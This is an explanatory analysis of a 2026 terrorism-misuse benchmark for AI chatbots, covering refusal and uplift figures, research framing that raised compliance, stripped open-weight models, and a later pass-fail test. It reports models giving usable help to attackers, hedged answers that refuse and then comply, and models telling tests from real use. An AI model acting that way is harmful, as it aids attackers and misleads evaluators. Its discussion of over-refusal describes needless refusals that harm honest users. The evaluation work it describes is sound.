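# The July 2026 report that AI models assist terror attacks, and the evidence behind it

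## What did The National report, and what was it based on?

On 1 July 2026 The National, an English-language newspaper in Abu Dhabi, published Damien McElroy's *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks*. AI models are the systems behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT. According to the subheading, Tech Against Terrorism, a small non-profit that works against terrorist use of the internet, had found that an Al Qaeda-aligned "module" (in Indian usage, a cell) used ChatGPT to research bomb-making before a deadly explosion in New Delhi. The attack took place in November 2025 at the Red Fort, a Mughal fortress.

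The story came out on the day Tech Against Terrorism released its own results. Its press release, *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026), announced a benchmark, a fixed set of questions that testers put to many AI models to compare their answers. In the July pilot, the benchmark's first run, about a third of the answers from 27 models gave a would-be attacker usable help. The release also cited an incident tracker with more than 30 public cases in which AI had assisted people involved in terrorism, violent extremism or mass violence.

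Ten days later the German broadcaster DW covered the same findings in *Could AI help al-Qaida and other groups plan terror attacks?* (2026). Its introduction described the result as "about one-third of AI chatbots", but the pilot counted answers rather than chatbots, and a single model could refuse one question and answer the next. In October McElroy covered a later test by the same organisation in *Test shows AI models likely to give advice for terrorist attacks* (2026).

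### Two claims in one headline

"AI models provide assistance to terror attacks" can mean that models give usable help when tested, or that real attackers have had such help. The July coverage contained both claims, which need different evidence.

To show that models give usable help, a tester needs a set of requests, a rule for grading the answers, and some measure of what the same person could have found without the model. The tester plays the attacker, so no real attacker is needed. The weakness of this method is that the test may not resemble real use. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review with more than 100 expert contributors, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release.

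An investigator needs the attacker's own conversations, from a seized phone or a company's records, or a court's findings about them, to show that the attacker had help from a chatbot. DW quotes an expert who told a UK parliamentary inquiry in late 2025 that court filings and forensic reports "increasingly document chat logs" in which suspects ask for bomb-making instructions or for justification. But security agencies often withhold the details, and outsiders then learn that a suspect used a chatbot but not what it gave him.

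Neither body of evidence can replace the other. A model could fail a test thousands of times even if no attacker had ever asked it the question. An attacker could also use a chatbot in a way that no test of weapons questions would detect. DW reports that the 16-year-old who stabbed classmates at a school in Pirkkala, Finland, in May 2025 had written a manifesto with ChatGPT's help. Even a complete chat log shows only what a person asked and received, and it is much harder to establish whether the attack would have failed without the answers. Rueben Dass, who studies terrorism at the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore, told DW that he expects many more attacks to involve AI in some way. He doubts that AI will make attacks more successful, or that it will by itself cause many more of them.

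The National's subheading conflates the two claims by crediting the Delhi finding to a "Tech Against Terrorism model". The organisation had announced a benchmark and a tracker of cases, not a model. The benchmark is based on questions researchers put to chatbots in 2026, so it cannot show what a cell in India typed in 2025. The Delhi claim has to rest on the record of that case.

### The organisation behind the findings

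Tech Against Terrorism says the United Nations launched it in 2016. It is a London-based not-for-profit run by the Online Harms Foundation. Its founder and executive director, Adam Hadley, told the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, the US military academy, that it grew out of a small UN research project funded by the Swiss government. He gave this account in a July 2025 interview, *A View from the CT Foxhole*. He had joined the project after an official working at the UN Security Council noticed his master's dissertation at King's College London, which used computer analysis of text to study *Dabiq*, the Islamic State group's magazine.

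Since then it has worked mostly on propaganda. Its main tool, the Terrorist Content Analytics Platform, helps analysts confirm that a video or document comes from a group that the United States has designated as terrorist. The platform then alerts the website hosting the material and stores a digital fingerprint of it. Hadley told CTC that the organisation had reported hundreds of thousands of items with a team of five to ten people. It has learned a lot from this work about what terrorists look for and share online. It began testing AI models more recently, and the July pilot was the benchmark's first run.

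Tech Against Terrorism has formal ties to the UN, but its benchmark figures are not a UN finding. The Security Council has recognised the organisation's efforts in four resolutions, and in June 2025 it signed a cooperation agreement with the Council's counter-terrorism directorate that covers the misuse of emerging technologies. It launched the benchmark at the United Nations in New York during Counter-Terrorism Week, which ran from 26 June to 2 July 2026. According to the United Nations, the week included about 40 side events that governments, universities, companies and civil society groups helped to organise. The calendar lists a session on artificial intelligence and the future of counter-terrorism, but none under the benchmark's name.

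The press release describes the benchmark as "built independently and self-funded". Tech Against Terrorism states that in ordinary years its money comes equally from democratic governments and the technology industry. The industry's share includes fees for services and contributions from the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, a body set up by Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube. Microsoft, Meta (which owns Facebook) and Google (which owns YouTube) also develop AI models. By self-funding the benchmark, the organisation avoided taking money for the test from companies with a stake in the ranking.

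Tech Against Terrorism has interests of its own. Its official profile of Hadley, *Adam Hadley CBE*, states that he is also chief executive of QuantSpark, a data analysis and AI consultancy. The two organisations are separate but have close ties. Hadley told CTC that the non-profit would not have survived on government grants and technology companies alone, and that it had drawn on "an almost pro bono pool of technical specialists". The July press release urges developers to test for terrorist misuse before they release a model, and offers the organisation's help. Tech Against Terrorism therefore gains if the industry takes its test seriously, which is a reason to examine how it produced the results, though not to dismiss them.

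In the 2025 interview, Hadley said that terrorists were using the internet much as they long had, and "we haven't seen a big shift with AI". He complained that the noise about AI was drawing attention away from some 400 websites that, in his team's assessment, terrorist organisations almost certainly owned or ran. A year later, his organisation described terrorist exploitation of AI as "no longer hypothetical". The publication Militant Wire, which DW quotes, wrote in December 2025 that incidents in which extremists used AI to plan, research and prepare attacks had risen notably that year.

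### Knowledge, guardrails and disposition

A chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that learns to predict the next piece of text by training on a very large amount of writing. To predict well, it has to learn much of what the writing is about, including chemistry, engineering and logistics. It can then help a student through a chemistry problem, or organise the coaches, deliveries and closing times for a wedding with 300 guests. The same knowledge of chemistry and skill in planning would also help a person who meant harm.

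Developers could try to leave the most dangerous material out of the training text, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists careful filtering of training data among its priorities for models that anyone can download. Developers can filter out weapons manuals but not chemistry in general, because a model that lacked chemistry would be a poor product.

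So developers also add guardrails, which are the training, filters and account checks meant to stop a model from giving harmful help. After the model has learned its general knowledge, developers show it examples of requests it should decline and reward it for declining them, until it usually refuses similar requests. Filters are separate programs that scan the user's question or the model's draft answer and block what looks dangerous. Account checks let a company warn, restrict or ban a customer. According to DW, a person who asks a chatbot how to make a bomb may get a rambling history of explosives, a permanent block on the account or, sometimes, if the wording is right, useful information.

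Two properties of a model are therefore at issue, its capability, which is what it can do, and its disposition, which is what it is willing to do and for whom. "Willing" here describes how the model responds and implies nothing about an inner life. A locksmith, by comparison, can open almost any front door in the street, but he will open yours only after you have shown him that you live there. His skill is the capability and his rule about proof is the disposition. A visitor with a convincing story about a lost key might get round the rule without changing the locksmith's skill.

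The distinction matters because developers can adjust a model's disposition separately from its capability. Capability tends to rise with each generation of models, because developers work towards it and customers pay for it. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies released new models with additional safeguards, after their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The companies relied on those safeguards to keep the wrong users from getting such help, if the models could give it.

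A refusal is therefore poor evidence that a model lacks the answer. A model that declines a question may answer it in full when it is reworded, while a model that agrees at once may produce only confident nonsense. Counting refusals measures only whether a model will answer, which is why Tech Against Terrorism insists that "a refusal rate is not a safety rating" and that the severity of the help matters more than how often a model declines.

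Uplift is how much further a model's answer takes someone than ordinary public sources would in similar time. A cook who asks a chatbot for the boiling point of water gets no uplift, since any search engine is as quick. If the cook instead asks for a week of dinners to suit a coeliac child and a diabetic grandfather, with a shopping list and a fixed budget, the chatbot provides uplift by producing in a minute what might have taken an evening on recipe websites, even though every recipe was already public. But if the menu contains wheat, which the child can't eat, the answer provides no uplift, however confident it sounds.

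The words "in similar time" matter a lot in that definition. Hadley conceded to DW that "a determined person will eventually find most information", but he thinks models change how quickly, easily and comprehensively they find it. Fewer answers would count as uplift if the definition allowed unlimited time to search. The meaning of "usable uplift" therefore depends on what the testers compared the model with and how long they allowed for the search.

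### Closed, open-weight and stripped models

How reliable guardrails are depends on who holds the model. People can use a closed model only through its provider's service. When someone asks ChatGPT a question, for example, OpenAI runs the model and sends back only the answer. The provider can therefore watch for misuse, tighten a filter quickly, close an account or withdraw the model. It may also face blame for failing to act on what it saw. DW reports that British Columbia plans to sue OpenAI over an alleged failure to report violent ChatGPT activity by the 18-year-old behind a school shooting there in February 2026.

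An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes its weights, the numbers, often many billions of them, that are set during training. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model, alter it and pass it on, and the developer cannot recall it. In the 2025 interview, Hadley recommended this kind of model to intelligence analysts who worried about leaks. He said they could install Llama, Meta's open-weight model, on machines with no outside connection, so their material would never leave the building. Anyone else who downloads an open-weight model can use it with the same privacy.

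A stripped model is an open-weight model that keeps its abilities after third parties have removed its tendency to refuse, a process practitioners call abliteration. A crime novelist might use one because the original kept declining to write a murder scene. The stripped copy will write the scene, but it will also answer requests that the original's developer had good reason to block. According to Tech Against Terrorism, free, publicly available tools can strip a model, and terrorist groups could run the result offline, where no one could monitor it.

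Organizations that had no part in the benchmark share the concern about safeguards on open-weight models. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes the risks of open-weight release as irreversible and the safeguards as relatively easy to remove. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, considers these models harder to safeguard because people can share and modify them without oversight. It adds that protective measures can still reduce the risk meaningfully, especially in combination, though none offers a hard guarantee.

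Who holds the model also affects what investigators can learn about attackers. According to The National, the Delhi cell used ChatGPT, a closed service whose provider can keep records beyond what remains on a user's phone. A stripped model on a private laptop leaves no record with any provider, and the police may learn of it only if they seize the laptop or someone tells them. Known cases are therefore likely to over-represent the big commercial chatbots. If stripped models seldom appear in court files, that would be weak evidence that attackers are not using them.

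## How was the July benchmark run, and how firm are its numbers?

Before testing any models, Tech Against Terrorism sorted the ways terrorists could misuse AI into a taxonomy of four broad domains, which divide into 13 pillars and then into individual types of misuse. The organisation counted 151 types in its July press release, though Hadley has also said 152. The difference doesn't affect the results, because the July pilot covered only 26 types, about 17% of the list.

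The testers based their requests on what terrorists are known to want from such tools. They sent the requests to 27 models, four closed and 23 open-weight, from developers in the United States, China, France, Canada and the United Arab Emirates. The smallest models had seven billion weights, and the largest were their developers' flagships. The testers included two stripped open-weight models as a worst case to compare with the standard versions.

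Each request was a single text prompt in English, and the testers did not rephrase or repeat it if a model declined. They used no jailbreaks (prompts worded to get past a model's guardrails) and gave the models no tools to act with. These choices made the test fairly easy for the models to pass.

The testers varied the framing of each request but kept the technical content the same. They wrote three versions, in which the user stated a harmful purpose, gave no particular purpose, or claimed to be a researcher. In a similar test about locks, three users would ask the same question about the same lock. One would say that he wanted to get into his neighbour's house, another would give no reason, and the third would say that he was studying lock design.

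Tech Against Terrorism calls this the first AI safety benchmark built specifically for terrorist and violent extremist misuse. Developers had already done some testing of their own. The Global Network on Extremism and Technology (GNET, 2026), a research network, reviewed their system cards, the documents that describe a new model and its safety tests. It found that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 listed extremism as a category of disallowed content, while Anthropic's cards for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 mentioned it as a scenario for red teaming, in which testers play the attacker. Neither company defined extremism in its cards, and Google's card for Gemini 3.5 Flash had no similar language. Outsiders cannot compare companies on tests like these. Tech Against Terrorism made a rough comparison possible by putting the same kinds of question to 27 models.

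### How many questions each model answered

Hadley has said there were nearly 2,500 graded responses in total, so each model answered about 92 questions if the testers divided them equally. The phrase "almost 2,500 single-shot prompts" in the press release could be read to mean that every model faced all 2,500, which would have produced about 67,500 answers.

DW gives a lower total of more than 2,300 requests, or about 85 per model. The testers may have discarded some answers they could not grade, but nothing in the press release explains the gap. The gap is too small to change any of the conclusions.

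The number of different requests matters more. Each model answered 92 questions covering 26 types of misuse, or three or four per type. If the testers used all three framings for every request, each model faced about 31 different requests, little more than one per type. The pilot can therefore support conclusions about all the models together much better than conclusions about one model or one subject.

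### Who or what graded the answers

The headline figure depends on how graders judged whether an answer would help an attacker. Tech Against Terrorism does not identify the graders in its press release. Hadley has written that his organisation graded the responses, but he did not say whether its analysts read them, whether they used another AI model, or how often two graders agreed.

Either human analysts or an AI could grade the answers. Analysts who have spent years on terrorist material should be good at recognising what a terrorist would find useful, but they get tired and become less consistent. An AI can quickly grade thousands of answers using the same instructions, but it may misjudge technical content, and its guardrails may stop it from assessing the worst answers.

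A different chatbot test from the same month disclosed more about its method. Resilience Media (2026) explained that its testers had 5,616 responses to grade, many containing extremist content, and worried that a small human team would tire and become inconsistent. They wrote a separate criterion for each prompt and had two AI models grade every response independently. They named both graders, xAI's Grok and a model from OpenAI, and had a category for responses that could not be graded, including cases where the grading model censored itself. Two AI graders can still make the same mistake, but readers know the method and can ask how often the graders disagreed.

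The refusal rate in the July pilot should be fairly reliable, because a full refusal is usually easy to recognise. "Usable uplift" is harder to grade, because the grader has to judge how much an answer adds to what a web search would have found. If one in five of the answers graded as usable were useless, the share of usable answers would fall from a third to about 27%. If the graders were too strict, the true share would be higher than a third. Readers can't tell from the published totals which kind of error was more common, or whether either was large.

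### Refusals, hedged compliance and usable help

The models refused fully in 57% of responses and gave usable uplift in around a third (32%, according to DW). Assuming none of the full refusals gave any uplift, the models answered without giving usable uplift in the remaining 10% or so.

Those answers could have been vague, wrong or no better than a web search. Some may also have been good responses to a doubtful request, such as a general explanation of why a substance is dangerous that leaves out anything a person could act on. Together with the refusals, they bring the share of responses without usable help to about 67%, which is a better measure of how often the guardrails worked than the refusal rate alone.

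Hedged compliance, in which the model opened with a refusal or a warning but then supplied the content, accounted for 15% of all responses. Counting refusals from the opening lines alone could have put the refusal rate as high as 72%. This is a reason to check how any published refusal rate was calculated, including those that developers report for their own models.

According to Tech Against Terrorism, hedged compliance was the largest category apart from full refusal. The remaining 28% of responses must have fallen into at least two other categories, each no bigger than 15%. If every hedged answer gave usable uplift, hedged answers made up nearly half of those that did. But a model can supply everything a user asked for and still add nothing to what a search engine would have found, so some hedged answers may not have given usable uplift.

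Hadley thinks that in these exchanges the model recognised the request as harmful, said so, and carried on. That fairly describes the text, and the user gets the content whether or not the model recognised the harm, but it may overstate how much recognition was involved. A language model produces its answer piece by piece, and training can teach it to begin with an apology without reliably changing what comes next.

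The published figure of 15% also does not separate responses that refuse and then give the content from those that warn and then give it. The first kind is plainly a malfunction, since the model does what it has just declined to do. The second may be exactly what the developer intended, much as a chemistry teacher tells the class that an acid burns skin and then explains how to dilute it. Whether a warning was enough depends on what came after it.

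### What the stated purpose changed

The models complied with 17% of requests when the user stated a harmful purpose and 42% when the user claimed to be doing research. This difference is the pilot's firmest result, because the testers changed only the framing and the figures combine results from all the models.

By a rough calculation, chance alone would seldom move the difference between two framings by more than four or five percentage points, and the observed difference was 25. This assumes that the three framings had equal shares of the answers, which gives each more than 800. The true margin of error is wider, because the same requests went to every model and the answers are not fully independent. It would have to be several times wider to put the result in doubt.

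Queries produced usable information more than twice as often when the testers gave a research purpose instead of a harmful one. DW's account makes this effect look smaller. It reports that 32% of queries produced usable information and that the figure "went up to 42%" when the testers presented the same question as research, but the 32% is an average for all three framings, including the research one.

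Tech Against Terrorism did not include a rate for the neutral framing in its press release, but it can be estimated. If the three framings were used equally often and "compliance" means the same as "usable uplift", an average of about a third implies that the models complied with around 40% of the neutral requests, almost the same as the rate for self-described researchers. On those assumptions, claiming to be a researcher made little difference compared with giving no reason, but the models complied much less often when the user stated a harmful purpose.

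The estimate depends heavily on what the testers counted as compliance. If they left out the hedged answers, the neutral rate would be nearer 25%, about midway between the other two. It matters which figure is right because the remedies differ. If the research claim is what weakens the guardrails, developers can train models to be more sceptical of it. If the models comply just as often when the user gives no reason, the problem is how they judge the content of the request, and that scepticism would achieve very little.

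Hadley's explanation is that safety training teaches a model both to help legitimate researchers and to refuse malicious users, and that these goals conflict when a request is framed as research. He sees the reliance on stated intent as a structural weakness in the guardrails. He has a good point, since a chatbot usually can't check what users say about themselves. A person who means harm can hide his purpose or lie about it, so a guardrail that responds mainly to stated harmful intent protects only against attackers who admit what they plan to do.

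### The figures without the stripped models

The two models stripped of their guardrails complied with 89% and 100% of requests. Including them makes sense if the aim is to show the worst case, but it raises the average for all 27. Most chatbot users use models that still have their guardrails, so the average of the other 25 is more relevant to them.

The rate for the other 25 models would be about 28% if every model answered the same number of questions and compliance counts as uplift. A third of 27 models' answers is equivalent to nine models that always help. The two stripped models account for 1.89 of those nine, which leaves 7.11 to divide among the other 25. Starting from DW's more exact figure of 32% gives 27%.

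The same method gives estimates for the other totals. The estimates for the two framings depend on the further assumption that the stripped models complied equally often whatever the user's stated purpose.

| Measure | All 27 models, as published | The 25 models with guardrails, estimated |
|---|---|---|
| Full refusals | 57% | 61% |
| Usable uplift | about 33% | about 28% |
| Compliance when the user stated a harmful purpose | 17% | about 11% |
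| Compliance when the user claimed to be a researcher | 42% | about 38% |

The correction lowers the headline figure by about five percentage points, but the main finding holds: more than a quarter of answers from ordinary models would still have given usable help. The effect of framing also looks stronger, because compliance among models with guardrails would have been more than three times as high under the research framing as under the harmful one. Including the stripped models in the published figures obscures some of this effect, since they comply with nearly every request, whatever reason the user gives.

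### Uneven coverage of subjects

The models refused about 80% of requests concerning explosives, but only about a third of requests concerning some other kinds of weapon. They also complied with roughly two-thirds of requests for help with the practical side of terrorist activity, such as planning and staying secure. Hadley concludes that developers built their guardrails around the questions they expected people to ask.

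That is plausible, because a developer who needs thousands of sample requests for safety training will probably include many about bomb-making, the example that comes to mind first. But a terrorist group spends much of its time on things like money, travel and communications, and a single question about any of these looks less alarming.

But another possible explanation is that developers accept a lower refusal rate on subjects where strictness would affect many more innocent users. Very few people need a chatbot's help with explosives, so a developer loses little by refusing nearly all such requests. A question about private communication could come from a journalist protecting a source or a woman hiding from a violent husband, and in many countries people can legally buy and own some of the weapons covered. Answers on these subjects may also help an attacker less, if they only repeat common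 knowledge. Deciding between the two explanations would require knowing how often the answers on each subject were usable, as well as how often the models refused.

The figures for individual subjects are also less certain than they look. If the testers spread their questions evenly, each type of misuse accounts for about 95 answers, but these come from asking 27 models the same three or four questions. A single question that sounded unusually alarming or innocent could move the rate for that subject by 20 points or more. The difference between 80% and a third is large enough to take seriously, but smaller differences may only reflect the choice of questions.

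### The ranking of models

Tech Against Terrorism ranked Anthropic's Claude and Falcon3 as the safest, with MiniMax, from China, close behind. Falcon3 is a family of small open-weight models from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. The two stripped models ranked lowest, along with two models from the French company Mistral. The organisation concluded that "open versus closed was not the dividing line".

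Sampling error limits how firmly the models can be ranked. The standard formula for a 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the measured share and *n* is the number of answers. For a model that refused 57% of 92 requests, the margin is about 10 percentage points, so its refusal rate on a larger set of similar questions could plausibly be anywhere from 47% to 67%. The margin for all the models' answers combined is only two points.

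The 10-point margin of error for a single model is probably too small, because the formula treats the 92 questions as unrelated. They were probably about 31 requests, each framed in three ways, and a model that refuses one version is more likely to refuse the others. If a model always treated the three versions alike, the 92 answers would provide no more information than 31, and the margin would grow to about 17 points. The framing changed many answers, so the true margin should be between 10 and 17 points.

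Chance also widens the gap between the top and bottom of any ranking. If the 25 models with guardrails were all equally likely to refuse, and each were asked 92 unrelated questions, chance alone would typically put about 20 points between the highest and lowest scores. The real effect is probably smaller, because the models seem to have been asked the same questions, and models tend to refuse the same requests. The position of the stripped models is not in doubt, but a difference of a few places among the rest means very little.

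The press release also does not give a formula for the ranking, though the organisation's emphasis on severity suggests that it gave some answers more weight than others. This matters most for small models such as Falcon3, which could score well either because they reliably refuse or because their answers are too poor to help anyone. In the second case, a more capable successor with the same guardrails might do much worse.

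The conclusion about open and closed models is sound but limited. One open-weight model near the top is enough to show that open-weight models can have effective guardrails at release. It doesn't show that the two groups perform equally well on average, and four closed models are too few to establish that. It also doesn't show that an open-weight model's guardrails will last once people have downloaded it.

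### Is "a third" a lower bound?

Tech Against Terrorism calls its results "a deliberately conservative floor" and says the real-world risk is higher. Hadley has also written that every figure from the pilot should be read as a lower bound. The benchmark's design supports this only in some respects.

The strongest support comes from the single-shot prompts. A person who can ask follow-up questions will get at least as much out of a model as a person who gets one answer, and usually more. Models also vary from one attempt to the next, so one refusal does not prove that a model would always refuse. Other researchers are working on tests that resemble real use more closely. The Christchurch Call Foundation, which grew out of the response to the 2019 mosque attacks in New Zealand, is developing a benchmark with the non-profit Digital Public Square. It will use AI to simulate whole conversations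 about radicalisation and violence, according to Digital Public Square's *Can AI Chatbots Safely Navigate Conversations Involving Radicalization to Violence?*

The mix of framings also lowered the average compliance rate. If the framings were equally common, the user announced a harmful purpose in about a third of the prompts, which few real attackers would do. Those prompts had by far the lowest compliance rate.

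Long conversations also give the provider of a closed model more chances to notice an attacker and step in. The testers graded each model's reply to a single message, so their results don't measure how well a provider would have detected a real user over several weeks.

Tech Against Terrorism cites the narrow coverage, but it is weaker support for the claim. Leaving out 125 types of misuse makes the result less complete, but not necessarily lower. If models gave usable help in 20% of responses on the untested types, the average for the whole taxonomy would be about 22%, well below a third. It could equally be higher, if developers have neglected the untested subjects. Testing only in English has a similarly uncertain effect. Guardrails may be weaker in languages for which developers had fewer training examples, but the answers may also be less accurate.

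The mix of models is a more serious problem. The average gives each of the 27 models the same weight, regardless of how many people use it. Open-weight models made up 85% of the sample, but the most popular chatbots run on closed models, so people might get usable help less often than the published third. For example, if closed models hypothetically gave usable help 20% of the time and open-weight models 35%, the pilot's average would be about a third. But if nine in ten users were on closed models, the average for users would be about 22%. Tech Against Terrorism found no clear divide between open and closed models, so the real difference may be smaller or may run the other way.

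It is also debatable whether attackers resemble ordinary users. An attacker who knows which models help most readily can choose one of those, while one who uses the chatbot already on his phone will get whatever help it gives. The pilot's average does not describe the help available to either of them.

The claim therefore holds only for the same models and the same subjects, where persistent questioning would very probably produce more usable help than the pilot recorded. It does not follow that a third is the least that the public, or terrorists in general, would get from AI models. The figure also describes the models as they were in mid-2026, and developers can change their guardrails with each release. CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* reported that Tech Against Terrorism had extended its testing to more than 130 models by October.

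### The cost of refusing legitimate users

The framing result is not simply a failure, because many people have good reasons to ask about terrorism. Content moderators have to recognise a bomb-making manual to remove it. Journalists and historians write about how past attacks happened, and the people who run stadiums have to plan for future ones. If chatbots refused every question about terrorist methods, they would refuse all of these people, as well as Tech Against Terrorism's own analysts.

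A model usually cannot distinguish these people from someone who is lying, and honest users far outnumber liars. Suppose 100,000 people tell a chatbot that they are researching terrorism, and ten of them are planning an attack. Refusing them all would deny help to those ten and to 99,990 harmless people. That could be justified if the answer would help somebody kill a large number of people, but it would be absurd if the question were about why a group chose its name.

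The right response depends mainly on how dangerous the requested content is. Detailed instructions for a weapon capable of mass murder are dangerous in almost anyone's hands, and the few researchers who need them have better sources than a public chatbot. A model that provides such instructions to a self-described researcher has failed, even if the claim is true. For less dangerous material, it can be reasonable to give a researcher the benefit of the doubt.

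A stated purpose can also reasonably affect the answer. A pharmacist will tell most customers how much of a painkiller is too much, because they need to know. If a customer says he wants to poison his wife, the pharmacist should refuse and call the police, even though the question about the dose is the same. Refusing people who announce a harmful purpose affects almost no honest users, so the gap between 17% and 42% is not in itself evidence of bad design. The 42% is worrying if the requests were for material that no chatbot should supply to an unverified stranger.

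It is difficult to judge from the totals whether the models should have withheld the answers they gave to researchers. Tech Against Terrorism treats every request in the pilot as harmful, and its headline measure counts only answers that go beyond what a web search easily finds. That should exclude most harmless background information. But the 26 types of misuse ranged from weapons to planning and security, and an answer can add something to a web search and still be reasonable to give to a historian. If the organisation published the compliance rate for researchers by severity, readers could see how much of the 42% came from the most dangerous requests.

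The pilot also could not detect overcaution, because all its prompts were harmful by design. A program that replied "I can't help with that" to every message would have ranked first, despite being useless. To detect overcaution, testers need a second set of questions that sound similar but are harmless.

Scale Labs, the research arm of the data company Scale AI, uses such questions in FORTRESS, a benchmark of risks to national security and public safety. FORTRESS gives each model an average risk score, which measures how readily it produces potentially harmful content, and an over-refusal score, which measures how often it refuses harmless requests. Lower is better on both, and a model with a low risk score but a high over-refusal score is too cautious.

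Early FORTRESS results show the trade-off. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, had the lowest risk score in the test, 14 out of 100, but its over-refusal score was almost 22. Its successor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, refused fewer harmless requests but had a much higher risk score. Someone who looked only at the risk scores would miss that the newer model had also become more useful to honest people. Anthropic has since replaced both models, and better training may allow newer ones to do well on both measures.

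Overcaution can also weaken security. Honest users whom a chatbot keeps refusing may switch to a model stripped of its safeguards, adding to demand for models that attackers can also download.

Developers have options besides refusing and complying. A model can answer a self-described researcher in general terms, explaining the history and principles but leaving out the details needed to act. The provider of a closed model can also check who a customer is before giving fuller answers. In the July pilot, a general answer would presumably have been counted among the roughly 10% of responses that were neither refusals nor usable help, along with answers that were vague or wrong.

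## What did the October test add about open models?

In the July pilot, an open-weight model was among the safest of the 27 tested, but the pilot could not show whether its guardrails would hold after people downloaded it. Tech Against Terrorism returned to the question in its October test. According to CBS News, it tested more than 130 models with hundreds of requests that a terrorist plotting an attack might make, and three in five models failed. Those that failed included models stripped of their guardrails, one of them an altered copy of a Meta model whose original version had scored very well.

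The October test was much larger than the July pilot. If every model faced at least 200 requests, the testers collected at least 26,000 answers, about ten times as many as in July. Giving each model more requests also measures its refusal rate more precisely. The margin of error for each model was at least 10 percentage points in July, but it would be under six with 300 unrelated requests. Some of the October prompts began with the user saying he was a terrorist and meant to cause mass harm.

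Other outlets soon repeated the figures. The Express Tribune's *3 in 5 AI models fail terrorism safety tests* (2026) is the Turkish news agency Anadolu's summary of the American broadcaster's story. Kitson (2026) gave the failure rate as 60%, rounded up in his headline to *Almost two-thirds of AI systems fail terrorism-related safety tests*. All three accounts describe the same research, so their agreement is not extra evidence for it.

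### One bad answer is enough to fail

A model fails the October test if it gives "one complete, specific answer about a mass-casualty subject" or scores below 90 out of 100 on the benchmark. A model that refuses almost everything but gives one such answer therefore fails, as does a model that helps with all sorts of requests and gets a low score.

The single-answer rule is strict because each extra prompt gives a model another chance to fail. If a model gives complete answers to a share *p* of mass-casualty prompts, and each failure is independent of the others, its chance of failing at least once in *n* prompts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Even if a model handled 99.5% of prompts correctly, its chance of failing a 200-prompt test would be 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 63%.

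| Share of mass-casualty prompts the model answers in full | Expected slips in 200 prompts | Chance of failing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2 | 18% |
| 0.5% | 1 | 63% |
| 1% | 2 | 87% |
| 2% | 4 | 98% |

The result depends on the length of the test as much as on the model. With 50 mass-casualty prompts instead of 200, the model that slips on 0.5% of them would fail only 22% of the time, and with 500 prompts it would fail 92% of the time. The chance of failing is also lower when prompts are related. If the 200 prompts were 67 requests in three versions each, and the model always treated the three versions alike, it would fail about 29% of the time. A failure rate under this rule is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the prompts concerned mass casualties and how much they differed.

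Grading errors also matter more when a single answer can fail a model. If graders wrongly marked one in 500 harmless answers as complete and specific, about a third of perfectly safe models would fail a test with 200 such prompts. The same error rate in July would have changed the headline figure by a fraction of a percentage point. Testers can guard against this with fairly little work by having a specialist read every answer that would fail a model.

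There is still a good case for failing a model over a single complete answer on a mass-casualty subject, because an attacker needs only one and an average can hide it. This strict rule also makes a pass more informative. About two in five models, or more than 50, gave no such answer in hundreds of requests. If a model gave none in 200 independent prompts of this kind, its true failure rate is probably below 1.5%.

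A fail is harder to interpret, since a model fails whether it lapses once or complies with every request. McElroy's October headline called AI models "likely" to give advice for terrorist attacks, but the pass rule doesn't justify that word, because a model that fails may be very unlikely to help with any particular request.

### Why the two headline figures show no trend

The July figure, a third, is a share of answers, while the October figure, three in five, is a share of models. Either can change without the other, so the two figures don't show that AI models became nearly twice as dangerous in three months.

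If every model in a test behaved like the one that slips on 0.5% of prompts, only one answer in 200 would be harmful, but about 63% of the models would fail, which is close to the October result. If instead a third of the models answered everything and the rest answered nothing, a third of the answers would be harmful and a third of the models would fail.

One July result is more comparable to the October one. Hadley has written that 15 of the 27 models in the pilot (56%) gave at least one answer on CBRNE weapons that went beyond what was publicly available online, compared with 60% in October. The July threshold was whether an answer went beyond public sources, while the October threshold was whether it was complete and specific. The comparison is therefore rough, but it gives no reason to think that models got much worse between the two tests.

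The October failure rate also depends on the choice of models, because every stripped model failed and each one the testers added pushed the rate up. Suppose the testers tried exactly 130 models and 78 failed. If ten of the 130 were stripped, 57% of the others failed, but if 50 were stripped, only 35% of the others did. Someone who uses only ordinary chatbots needs the rate without the stripped models, for the same reason as in July.

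### From 97 to about 3

In the October test, Meta's small model, with eight billion weights, scored 97 out of 100 as released and about three after its tendency to refuse was removed. According to The Express Tribune, the original refused requests about attacks, terrorist financing and radicalisation, while the altered version answered them in detail.

This before-and-after comparison is more informative than the overall failure rate. The two versions share an origin and nearly all their knowledge, so differences in size or training data can't explain a drop of 94 points. One pair of models could still be unusual, but the two stripped models in the July pilot also complied with nearly every request. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that the AI developer Anthropic removed the safety restrictions from a recent Chinese open-weight model in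 September, and that the model then complied with every harmful request in one set of tests.

The original model's score of 97 reflects well on Meta's safety training and fits the pilot's conclusion that open-weight models can refuse as reliably as closed ones. But any such score applies only to the version tested. An office or school can rely on the 97 because nobody there will tamper with the model. A government assessing how much the model adds to the risk of terrorism should look at the modified version's score of three, because an attacker can choose which version to download.

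Hadley has acknowledged that removing a model's safeguards can make it perform worse, and that the process is less certain with the largest models. An altered model might therefore answer every question but get some of the answers wrong. The before-and-after scores show how much its willingness to answer changed, but don't show how much of its ability it kept.

### A small stripped model and a guarded frontier model

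If the best chatbots refuse to help a would-be attacker, he can turn to a weaker model that will. How dangerous that is depends on how much less help the weaker model gives him.

A model with eight billion weights is small enough to run on a good home computer. Hadley has pointed to a Chinese open-weight model published in July 2026 that has 2.8 trillion, 350 times as many. Small models store less information, make more mistakes and fail sooner on long tasks. They still write fluently, so the smoothness of an answer about chemistry doesn't show whether it is true.

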